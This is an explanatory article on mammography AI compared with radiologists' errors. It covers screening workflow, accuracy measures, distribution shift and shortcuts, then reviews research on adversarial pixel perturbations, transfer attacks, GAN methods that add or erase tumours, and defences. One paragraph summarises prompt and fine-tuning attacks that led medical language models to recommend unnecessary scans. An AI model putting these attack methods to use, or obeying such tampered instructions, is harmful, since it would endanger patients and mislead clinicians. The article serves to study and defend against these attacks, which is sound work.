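# Adversarial attacks and distribution shift in mammography and medical imaging AI, compared with radiologists' errors

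## How radiologists and AI systems read mammograms

Mammography is X-ray imaging of the breast. Screening programmes offer it at regular intervals to women without symptoms, because treatment works better when cancer is found early. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women.

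Someone must read every one of those examinations, and in some places software now does part of the reading. An AI reader is software that gives a mammogram a suspicion score or a recall decision, alone or alongside radiologists. It can fail when someone has tampered with the image, when the scanner or its settings change, or when it has learned to rely on a clue unrelated to disease. Radiologists also make errors, often on different images and for different reasons, so the software's error rate means little without radiologists' error rate on comparable images.

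### The image and what is in it

A standard screening examination has four views: each breast from above and at an angle from the side. The images are large. The Google system tested on British mammograms in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) rejects any image smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels.

Radiologists and AI systems normally read a processed version of what the detector recorded. According to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026), the machine first corrects for defective detector elements and uneven response, which gives a "for processing" image. That image has far more brightness levels than the human eye can distinguish, so the manufacturer's software compresses the range. The software also adjusts local contrast and may sharpen edges or suppress noise to produce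 the "for presentation" image that the radiologist sees. Each manufacturer has its own software, clinics run different versions of it, and some suppliers adjust the images' appearance to suit local preferences.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) reports that AI companies build their products for these processed images largely because clinics rarely store the unprocessed data for long. It adds that the processing probably loses some information. AI systems therefore read images that manufacturers tuned for human eyes, and a software update can change those images even when the breast, the X-ray dose and the detector stay the same.

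Radiologists search the four views for a few signs. Microcalcifications are specks of calcium, often well under a millimetre across. Most are harmless, but a tight cluster of irregular specks can be the only visible sign of a cancer still confined to the milk ducts. A mass is a lump visible in more than one view, and a spiky or blurred edge makes it more suspicious than a smooth one. An asymmetry is a patch of denser tissue with no counterpart in the other breast. An architectural distortion is an area where the normal strands of tissue pull towards a point, sometimes with no visible lump. Dense breast tissue and cancers both look white on the image, so dense tissue can hide any of these signs except the brighter calcifications.

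### One reader, two readers, arbitration

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. Most organised European programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram and colleagues arbitrate disagreements. In Britain, the readers need not be radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) lists breast clinicians and specially qualified radiographers among them. British programmes invite women aged 50 to 70 every three years.

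Double reading varies between services. At four of the five British services in the study by Kelly and colleagues, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Some services arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others send every proposed recall to arbitration, even when both readers favor recall.

Arbitration is meant to reduce false alarms, and it does, but it also overrules some correct suspicions. Warren and colleagues had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate cases from two London centres, then checked the outcomes against 39 months of follow-up. Under ordinary human double reading, at least one reader had wanted to recall 8.7% of the women who turned out to have no cancer. Arbitration reduced that to 3.5%. The share of all cancers flagged, including those found only later, also fell, from 55.7% to 48.0%.

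A recalled woman returns for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, though most recalled women do not have cancer. Some women with cancer are not recalled. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one is called an interval cancer. Some interval cancers are reading errors, but others grow quickly after the screen or were hidden in dense tissue at the time. Researchers can count interval cancers only if they follow women after the day of the screen.

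### From pixels to a decision

Current AI readers are deep neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic operations in sequence using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In a typical design, the early operations respond to edges and specks, later ones respond to combinations of these, and the last one produces a score. Developers train the network on mammograms labeled with known outcomes, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that cancers score higher and normal images score lower. The network learns to use whatever pixel patterns predicted the labels, usually without being given a definition of a mass.

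An AI reader recommends recall when its score for a case exceeds a threshold, called the operating point, which someone has to choose. The score is not necessarily a probability of cancer; Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system was not perfectly calibrated to give one. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, which used a commercial AI reader with four preset thresholds. The software served as an extra check on routine double reading of 10,889 women, and human arbiters reviewed any case that it flagged and the readers had passed. At the second-strictest threshold, this check found 11 more cancers and raised recalls by 11.3%. In simulation, the strictest threshold raised recalls by 9.3% and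 missed one of those 11 cancers.

Radiologists also use information from outside the current images. The arbiters in Aberdeen declined to recall 1,290 of the cases that the software had flagged, in 53.6% of them because comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Google's system uses only the four current views. It is unclear whether earlier images would help software as much. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which adding earlier scans did not significantly change how well the software distinguished mammograms with cancer from those without.

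### Where the software sits

In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist sees the AI's score and its marks on the image, and decides. In a second arrangement, the AI replaces one of the two human readers, and cases where it disagrees with the remaining reader go to arbitration. In triage, the AI scores each case first, and the score determines how many radiologists read it. The Swedish MASAI trial, for example, was designed to send cases scoring 1 to 9 to one reader and cases scoring 10 to two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*.

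The harm from a software error depends on the software's role. When the software assists a radiologist, a wrong score matters only if it sways the radiologist. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite visible evidence against it. When the software replaces the second reader, a false alarm takes up arbitration time, and only one radiologist is left to catch a cancer the software misses. In triage, a falsely low score means that only one radiologist reads a mammogram that needed two.

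Staff shortages are a large part of AI's appeal in mammography. Warren and colleagues put the British shortfall of radiologists at 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028. Double reading also requires two experts to read each examination, although nearly all are normal.

Some clinics and screening programmes use AI in 2026, but adoption is uneven. Kelly and colleagues wrote in March that screening programmes had not widely adopted modern AI. De Vries and colleagues reported its use in some United States clinics, in Hungary, and in the screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region. *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening* (Nordic Life Science, 2026) reports that several Swedish regions have also introduced it. American uptake looks higher in a survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% of whom said they had implemented AI detection tools (AuntMinnie,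 *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*, 2026). The figure for all radiologists could well be lower, because the respondents were specialists who chose to answer a survey about AI.

Kelly and colleagues describe the NHS programme as requiring two human readers. The randomised EDITH trial is meant to compare ordinary double reading with AI as second reader and with AI triage, in 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), lists May 2026 as the planned date of first enrolment.

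### Measuring a reader

Nearly every study of AI readers uses the same four measures, which a worked example can help distinguish. The example assumes 10,000 women screened at the approximate rates that Kelly and colleagues recorded at their five services in the mid-2010s: 4% of women recalled, 8 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, and about 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000.

| | Cancer found at this screen or before the next | No cancer found in that time | Total |
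|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 29 | 9,571 | 9,600 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is the share of screened women called back for further tests, here 400 of 10,000, or 4%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, 80 of 109, or 73%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who are not flagged, 9,571 of 9,891, or 96.8%. One in five of the recalled women has cancer.

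Sensitivity depends heavily on which cancers are counted, so a figure quoted without its follow-up period is close to uninterpretable. If only the cancers detected at this screen count, sensitivity is 100% by definition. Adding the cancers found at the next round three years later, about 68 per 10,000 in the same data, lowers it to 80 of 177, or 45%, for the same readings. The choice also affects results for AI. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only screen-detected cancers, and 54.1% when they counted all cancers found within 39 months.

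Specificity is also misleading because nearly all screened women are healthy, so one percentage point represents 99 of the 10,000 women in the table. A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Kelly and colleagues set a margin of five percentage points, which for specificity would allow up to 495 additional false alarms per 10,000 women, more than the programme's 400 total recalls. The gap they observed between the software and the first reader was much smaller, at 0.9 points. The EDITH trial defines its margin in recalls instead, and allows 2 more per 1,000 women, or 20 in the table.

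The fourth measure, AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cancer case. The 109 women with cancer and the 9,891 without form about 1.08 million pairs, and the AUC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 0.5. Google's system reached 0.978 on screen-detected cancers. Adding the same amount to every score raises the recall rate at a fixed threshold but does not change the AUC, because the order of the scores stays the same.

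### Three sources of failure

Attackers cause failures on purpose, and the risk they pose depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, a stranger who can only submit images poses a different risk from an insider with access to the hospital's image archive. One method of attack is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to pixel values, computed to alter a model's output while the image looks the same to a person. The attacker tailors the change to the weights of the target network or a similar one. Radiologists don't rely on those weights, so there is little reason to expect the same change to mislead them too. Another method is to tamper with the medical content of a real image, for example by adding or removing a tumour. A radiologist may be just as vulnerable to this as the software, because the evidence in the image is false.

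Distribution shift, which can happen without an attacker, is any difference between the images a model was built or calibrated on and those it meets in use. It can come from a new machine, a software update or a different mix of women. A radiologist may notice that the images look odd and ask what changed, while an AI system with fixed weights and a fixed threshold processes them as before. For this reason, De Vries and colleagues had the Aberdeen service hold off all changes to its mammography machines during their study, which is sensible in a study but hard to keep up in an ordinary clinic. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025) cites evidence that changes in image processing also affect how often radiologists detect microcalcifications.

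A change in who attends screening can affect radiologists' recall rates more than the software's. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the first human reader recalled 11.8% of women at their first screen, who have no earlier images for comparison, and 5.5% of all women. The software's rates were 7.1% and 6.5%. On these figures, if a service draws in many new women, its human recall rate should rise much more than its software's. This may apply to England, where uptake of first invitations reached 63.6% in 2024/25, the highest in ten years.

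Training can also teach a network shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data without being signs of the disease. Suppose a cancer centre supplied most of the positive images, and its machines stamp a distinctive marker in the corner. A network can lower its training error by responding to the marker. A radiologist ignores the marker because she knows what a tumour is, whereas the network has only the labels to learn from. Tests on images from the same hospitals will not expose the problem, because the marker predicts cancer there too. It appears when the software is used at a hospital where the marker does not predict cancer. Shortcuts and distribution shift therefore often appear together, but they have different remedies. Moving the threshold can compensate for scores that have all drifted upwards, but it cannot correct a network's reliance on the marker.

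Comparing the software's marks with the cancer's location is a partial check on whether it relied on a shortcut. Google's system flagged 25.0% of the women who later developed interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues found that it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of those flagged cases and the precise lesion in 58.1%. A misplaced mark does not prove that the system used a shortcut, since the early signs of a cancer can be diffuse and hard to enclose in a box. But a case-level score counts a detection even when the system marked the wrong breast.

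## Pixel changes too small to see

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of a system for diabetic eye disease, the first image-reading software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician. Within days, researchers at Harvard and MIT posted experiments in which they made similar software misread nearly every image in a test set by altering the images in ways the researchers themselves could not see.

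Spammers had long used similar attacks, padding their emails with harmless words to get past filters, and computer scientists had been fooling classifiers of everyday photographs for about five years. The new claim was that medicine offered attackers unusual opportunities and rewards.

### Three medical classifiers

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems. The first checked photographs of the retina for diabetic damage serious enough to refer, the second checked chest X-rays for a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the third distinguished melanomas from benign moles. For all three, the researchers took the same standard network, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs called ImageNet, and trained it further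 on public medical images.

They computed an adversarial perturbation for each test image twice, once using the victim classifier's own weights and once using a separately trained network of the same design. They then tested the altered images on the victim classifier. The table gives the AUC in each case.

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
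| Perturbation computed on the victim itself | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Perturbation computed on a separate network | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.071 |

An AUC of zero means that the attack made every diseased image score below every healthy one. The researchers could do this only because they knew the correct answer for each image and pushed the score the other way. The classifiers also gave their wrong answers with high confidence, averaging 100% when the attack used their own weights.

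The group also tried a visible patch, computed once and pasted onto any image, which reduced the AUC to almost zero on all three tasks. As a control, they pasted on a piece of a real image that the classifier rated strongly. This control patch lowered the AUC modestly on retinal photographs, to 0.828, but on chest X-rays it lowered the AUC to 0.539. Covering part of the X-ray may therefore account for much of the computed patch's effect on that task.

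A later article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), made the work widely known. Its example was a benign mole, which the classifier rated benign with more than 99% confidence before the perturbation and malignant with 100% confidence afterwards.

Neither publication reports a test with doctors. The 2018 paper describes the perturbations as imperceptible, but that was the researchers' own impression. The two versions of the mole look the same in print, so it is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that a dermatologist would read them the same way.

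### How the attack works

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published what is now the textbook formula:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. L is the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. In training, developers hold the images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount, ε.

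A simple linear model shows why such a small amount can be enough. Suppose a model multiplies each of one million pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and treats the total as the log-odds of cancer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of cancer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. Let ε be 0.0005, which is about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary 256-level image, or two steps in a 4,096-level one.

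If the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, each pixel adds 0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005 to the log-odds, and a million pixels add 5. A score of 1% corresponds to log-odds of about −4.6, so the attack raises the log-odds to about +0.4, or a score of 60%. Reversing the changes would lower a suspicious mammogram's score from 60% to 1%.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.0005 on the toss of a coin, most of the contributions cancel. The total that typically remains grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If all weights are the same size, it is about 1,000 × 0.000005 = 0.005, which moves a 1% score to 1.005%. The aligned change produces a total a thousand times as large, though it moves each pixel by the same amount.

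Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the linear argument explains their behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its altered version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this contradicts the assumption behind the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues. The linear example still shows how a million tiny changes can add up, but it can't predict how far a particular AI reader's score would move.

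*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises a different account, in which networks learn faint patterns that do predict the label but that a small change can erase or reverse. On this account, the attack exploits something close to a shortcut.

The one-step formula uses only the gradient at the original image. Iterative attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient at the new image, and repeat. After each step, they bring any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within ε of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this method, called projected gradient descent, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it reached nearly the same loss every time, so they conjectured that no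 other gradient-based attack would do much better. Finlayson and colleagues used 20 such steps in 2018.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who has the model's weights is the worst case for the defender. Few outsiders would have a commercial AI reader's weights, though an employee or a thief might. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on it, and hope it also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer.

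How well an attack transfers depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) measured this on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They assumed an attacker who wants to cause any wrong answer, can change only the input image, must keep the change subtle, and can neither see the target's weights nor submit trial images to it.

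The chest X-ray results below come from a public set of 112,120 images. The target and substitute models both started with random weights, and each figure is an average over the one-step and iterative attacks.

| Substitute model | Target's AUC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.75 |
| Same design, same training images | 0.48 |
| Same design, different training images | 0.56 |
| Different design, same training images | 0.64 |
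| Different design, different training images | 0.65 |
| Different design, half as many different images | 0.69 |

So an attacker who knows neither the model's design nor its training images does some damage, but far less than the collapse Finlayson and colleagues reported. The "different" training images still came from the same public collection, and an attacker with images from another country and other machines would probably do even less damage.

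As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled each perturbation's pixel changes to random positions, and the AUC on chest X-rays stayed at 0.75. The damage came from the arrangement of the changes, as in the linear example. Ordinary detector noise is therefore very unlikely to cause this kind of failure, which distinguishes the failure from those caused by distribution shift.

Attacks transfer more easily when developers start from a network trained on ImageNet, which many do because it learns faster and often ends up more accurate. When both target and substitute started this way and shared a design, the target's AUC on chest X-rays fell from 0.78 to 0.31. With different designs it fell to 0.50. The effect was larger for retinal photographs and mostly reversed for microscope images, where starting from ImageNet had not improved accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues used the same ImageNet-trained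 network throughout and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, also assumed that the attacker had the target's training data. The second set of results from Finlayson and colleagues was therefore close to the best an attacker without the weights could expect.

There is also some doubt about whether the changes are invisible. Bortsova and colleagues compared original and altered images side by side and found the perturbations most noticeable on X-rays, where they were already visible, though subtle, at the strength used in the table. The researchers judged the images themselves, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts instead. Changes are easier to spot side by side than in clinical reading, where nobody has the original to compare. But radiologists zoom in and stretch the contrast, which might bring out a faint pattern that a casual look would miss.

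Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep a system's design and training data partly secret and to avoid standard components, while still publishing how they evaluated it. This would make it harder for an attacker to build a good substitute for the system, but also harder for a hospital to tell whether the training images resemble its own or contained an obvious shortcut. That looks like a poor trade for mammography, since scanners and software change all the time, even when nobody is attacking the system.

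### Who would gain, and the easier frauds

Finlayson and colleagues describe motives that are mostly financial and mostly American. A doctor paid per procedure could alter images so that an insurer's software approves unnecessary surgery. They cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal retinal images so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it must cover. A drug company could shift the tumour measurements in a trial that uses software to make them.

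Some motives are less plainly bad. In their 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain her patient needs an opioid and chooses phrases that will get the prescription past an insurer's risk model. They also note that simply rotating an image to a particular angle can change a classifier's answer. A dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, so choosing a particular one would be hard to call tampering.

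But anyone able to alter images before they reach the software could usually commit a simpler fraud, such as submitting another patient's scan, exaggerating the report, or billing for a more expensive service. The 2019 article concedes that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, while inflated billing was rampant.

It replies that the easy frauds will stop working. Suppose an insurer demands that software confirm a melanoma before it pays for surgery. Fraudsters would first submit pictures of other people's melanomas. The insurer would then check that each picture belongs to the right patient, which is feasible because X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often about as distinctive as fingerprints. A perturbed image of the right patient would pass that check. If fraudsters perturb only images of borderline cases, even an expert reviewer could not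 say that the software's answer was wrong.

This scenario is coherent, but it works only if software controls the payment, the insurer checks identity, and nobody compares the file with a digital fingerprint stored when the machine took the image. Mammography screening mostly fails the first condition, because at least one person still reads the mammogram in all the usual arrangements. In the United States, a dishonest radiologist who wants more biopsies can recommend them without altering the image.

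A saboteur, unlike a fraudster, doesn't need an insurer to pay. A perturbation that lowered triage scores would leave some mammograms that show cancer with one reader instead of two, and that reader wouldn't notice the change. But an attacker with that much access might do more harm by adding or removing a visible tumour, which could mislead the radiologist as well as the software. The objection that there are easier frauds therefore seems right for screening as most programmes now run it. It would be much weaker if an insurer made payment depend on an AI score, or if a programme let software clear normal mammograms without a radiologist.

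### An attack on models that compare mammograms

Some research models compare a mammogram with an earlier one, as radiologists do. A group at the University of Pittsburgh asked whether this comparison gives an attacker another way to attack the model.

Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, used images from 590 women, 293 with cancer and 297 without. Each woman had a current examination and a normal one from about a year earlier. The target model took both examinations and gave weight to the difference between them. The attackers had only a substitute model that took the current examination, and they altered only that examination.

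An iterative attack produces a series of altered images. The Pittsburgh group kept those that fooled the substitute model and compared them with the woman's earlier mammogram. If she had cancer, they picked the image most similar to that earlier, normal examination, so that little seemed to have changed. If she did not have cancer, they picked the least similar image.

This reduced the target's AUC from 0.704 to 0.205. The best standard attack in the same comparison reduced it to 0.286, so choosing by similarity helped, but existing methods already achieved most of the reduction. When the substitute had a different design from the target, the new attack lowered the AUC only to 0.418, which is consistent with what Bortsova and colleagues had found. An AUC of 0.418 is slightly worse than guessing, so the model would be useless but not reliably wrong.

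Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. All the images came from one group of patients, so the substitute had learned from data similar to the target's. The attacker also needed each woman's earlier mammogram and had to know whether she had cancer. The target was weak even before the attack, with an AUC of 0.704. Google's system reached 0.978 on screen-detected cancers, although the two sets of cases differ too much for a strict comparison. The target used one view per breast, shrunk to 350 by 400 pixels, which is about a fortieth of the pixels in the smallest image Google's system accepts.

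Zhou and colleagues do not report having radiologists read the altered mammograms. If the changes were as faint as intended, the attack would have misled the software through its use of earlier images without changing the differences a radiologist would find between the two examinations.

The Harvard, Rotterdam-led and Pittsburgh groups all attacked models they had built, not products that a regulator had cleared. Their results show that the usual network designs are vulnerable, but don't measure how often any AI reader on sale would fail. A commercial product's weights, image checks and surrounding software could make an attack harder or easier.

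Systems that include a language model can be attacked in other ways. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in 2025, describes experiments on three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o from May 2024, using 1,200 patient notes. The attacks changed either the hidden instructions that accompany a user's question or the examples used in further training. One aim was to make the models recommend unnecessary X-rays and CT scans. The experiments used only text, so they cannot show how a model that reads mammograms would respond. They do suggest that a hospital connecting such a model to its imaging will have to protect the instructions as well as the pixels.

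### Defences and what they cost

The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the most damaging perturbation δ of the permitted size for each image x with correct label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ so that even this worst case does little harm. Developers must run a multi-step attack on every batch of images, which makes training much slower. The network also needs to be larger than one trained only on clean images.

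Adversarial training gives only partial protection. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. In Pittsburgh, adversarial training raised the target model's AUC under attack from 0.205 to 0.548, which is still barely better than guessing. It also lowered the AUC on unaltered mammograms from 0.704 to 0.685. In a screening programme, that loss would apply to every examination, even if no attack ever occurred.

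In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) found a possible way to avoid this loss of accuracy. Adversarial training clearly reduced accuracy on two small datasets (917 knee MRI scans and 888 chest CT scans), but much less on about 191,000 chest X-rays. The group then used separate normalisation layers, which rescale signals between steps of the network, for clean and altered images. With this change, accuracy did not differ significantly from that of ordinary training, even on the small datasets.

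*Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues, 2024) points out, however, that in use nobody knows beforehand whether an image is clean or altered, so it is unclear which layers to send it through. A model that is accurate with one set of layers and resistant with the other therefore still faces some of the trade-off between accuracy and resistance.

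Han and colleagues also had six radiologists judge the models' saliency maps, which help explain a model's output by highlighting the pixels that most influence it. The radiologists rated maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous match).

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
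| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Chest CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large and supports the idea that ordinary networks rely on faint patterns that mean nothing to a radiologist. But the best average rating is only a little above the middle of the scale. The radiologists' ratings of the maps also don't show whether they would have diagnosed patients better with the maps or noticed an altered image.

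Hao and colleagues tried to reduce the trade-off for mammograms. They added a term to the training objective that rewards features strongly correlated with the correct label in both clean and altered images. They tested it on 9,548 mammograms from two sources, one using Hologic machines and the other GE machines, and report that it outperformed several existing methods. But their test attacks changed pixel values by at most 0.0001, a hundredth of the size used in the Pittsburgh attack on paired examinations. The new term also offers no obvious protection against shortcuts such as a hospital's corner marker, which can correlate strongly with the label and would remain visible after a tiny change in pixel values.

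Another approach is to clean the image before the model receives it, for example by smoothing away fine noise. Dong and colleagues warn in their survey that this is riskier for medical images than for ordinary photographs, because the signs of disease often occupy only a few pixels. In mammography, a filter strong enough to remove a perturbation might also blur a cluster of microcalcifications.

Detectors try to identify altered images before the diagnostic model processes them, without changing the model itself. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. The study's mammogram classifier was right on 76.4% of clean images and 23.9% of attacked ones. These figures add up to almost 100%, as do those for the other two image types, which suggests that the attack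 reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones.

When the attack changed pixels by up to 0.004, the best of five detectors classified clean and altered mammograms with 100% accuracy, and the worst with 67.1%. All five did less well on very small perturbations, but Joel and colleagues argue that such weak attacks seldom change the diagnosis. However, these attacks targeted only the diagnostic model. Bortsova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about a detector can often design the perturbation to evade it too.

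On a mixture of clean and altered mammograms, the detector raised the classifier's accuracy from 50.2% to 76.4%, compared with 66.6% for adversarial training. This comparison overstates the detector's advantage because the 76.4% excludes the altered images it caught. An adversarially trained classifier still attempts to diagnose those images. With a detector, a radiologist has to read them without the software, or the clinic has to retrieve the originals.

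## Cancers added to and removed from mammograms

A perturbation too small to see leaves the signs of disease in place, so a radiologist can still read the image correctly. An attacker who erases a tumour from the image, or draws one in, may mislead the radiologist as well as the AI. Two experiments tested this on mammograms using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a small one in Zurich in 2018 and a larger one in Pittsburgh in 2021.

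### How a network learns to draw or erase a tumour

A GAN consists of two networks that developers train against each other. The generator produces images. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and gives each a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. Zakka, Saheb and colleagues (2020), in *MammoGANesis*, give the usual training objective:

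min over G, max over D of: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Here x is a real image, G(z) is the image the generator makes from an input z, and D is the discriminator's score. If the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, both terms equal log 0.9 and the total is about −0.21. If it gives every image 0.5, the total drops to about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the total and the generator to lower it. In theory, the generator ends up making images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

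In many GANs, the input z is random noise and the output is a synthetic image, generated entirely by the model and belonging to no patient. To tamper with a real mammogram, developers use that mammogram as the input instead of noise. They train a generator to erase cancers by giving it mammograms with cancer and giving the discriminator mammograms without cancer as its real examples. The output then scores well only if it looks like a normal mammogram. Swapping the two sets of images trains a generator to add cancers. Developers don't need to mark the tumours or describe what they look like to train either generator.

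Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, trained two generators together, one to add signs of cancer and one to remove them. The altered image must still look like the same woman's breast, so the CycleGAN method sends each image through both generators and penalises any difference between the original and the version that comes back.

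The Pittsburgh group, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, penalised changes to the image directly. Training adjusted their generator to lower this quantity, in which y is the original mammogram:

−log D(G(y)) + ‖G(y) − y‖² / ‖y‖²

The first term falls as the altered image comes to resemble the other class. The second adds up the squared change in every pixel, relative to the squared pixel values of the original. A tumour fills a small part of the image, so replacing it raises the second term much less than redrawing the whole breast would.

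Neither method guarantees that the generator changes only tumours, because the generator learns any difference between the two sets of images. In the Zurich study, it first altered brightness and contrast, then the amount of glandular tissue, then the thickness of the skin, and only later individual masses. It tended to put new masses over existing islands of tissue or harmless calcifications. Becker and colleagues thought the added masses generally looked more realistic than the areas where the generator had removed one.

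### The Zurich experiment

Becker and colleagues trained their network on 680 mammograms from 334 patients in two public collections. Three radiologists looked at 30 altered and 30 original images, each only 256 by 256 pixels. For each one, they rated how likely they would be to recall the woman and said whether they thought a computer had modified the image.

The researchers scored the recall ratings against the original diagnosis. If the alterations had completely reversed the radiologists' judgement, the AUC on altered images would have fallen well below 0.5, because the radiologists would have rated the added cancers above the erased ones. One radiologist's AUC fell from 0.85 on the original images to 0.63 on the altered ones, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two radiologists' AUCs hardly changed, though they had also been lower on the originals. Only the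 first radiologist was better than chance at recognising altered images, with an AUC of 0.66.

The group then repeated the experiment with 72 images of 512 by 408 pixels. All three radiologists now diagnosed cancer less well on the altered images, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 on the originals. But they easily recognised which images had been altered, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97. A checkerboard pattern, a known by-product of how GANs enlarge images, had become easier to see, and the radiologists knew roughly what to look for from the first round.

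So a radiologist could notice that something was wrong with an image and still be unable to tell whether the woman had cancer. In a clinic, that would probably lead to a repeat mammogram, which is much better than a missed tumour. Becker and colleagues did not consider an attack imminent, because the technology was not yet good enough. Even their larger images had only about a hundredth of the pixels in a clinical mammogram.

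### The Pittsburgh attack

Zhou and colleagues had far more data, 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the other 918 had remained free of it for at least a year. The group shrank the images to 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, which is between 18% and 29% of the original pixel count.

They trained a single classifier, based on a standard network called VGG11, on 80% of the data. The test set contained 74 images with cancer and 364 without. The generators altered each image, and the classifier scored both the original and the altered version. A score above 0.5 counted as a diagnosis of cancer.

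| | Cancer erased | Cancer added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 74 | 364 | 438 |
| Classifier correct on the original | 44 | 319 | 363 |
| Diagnosis changed on the altered version | 42 | 209 | 251 |
| Share changed | 95.5% | 65.5% | 69.1% |

The percentages count only images that the classifier had read correctly before the attack. This is fair, because a cancer that the classifier had already missed can't show whether the attack worked. But the classifier behind the 69.1% figure had missed 30 of the 74 images with cancer before the attack. It read 82.9% of the original images correctly, slightly fewer than the 83.1% it would have got right by calling every image normal.

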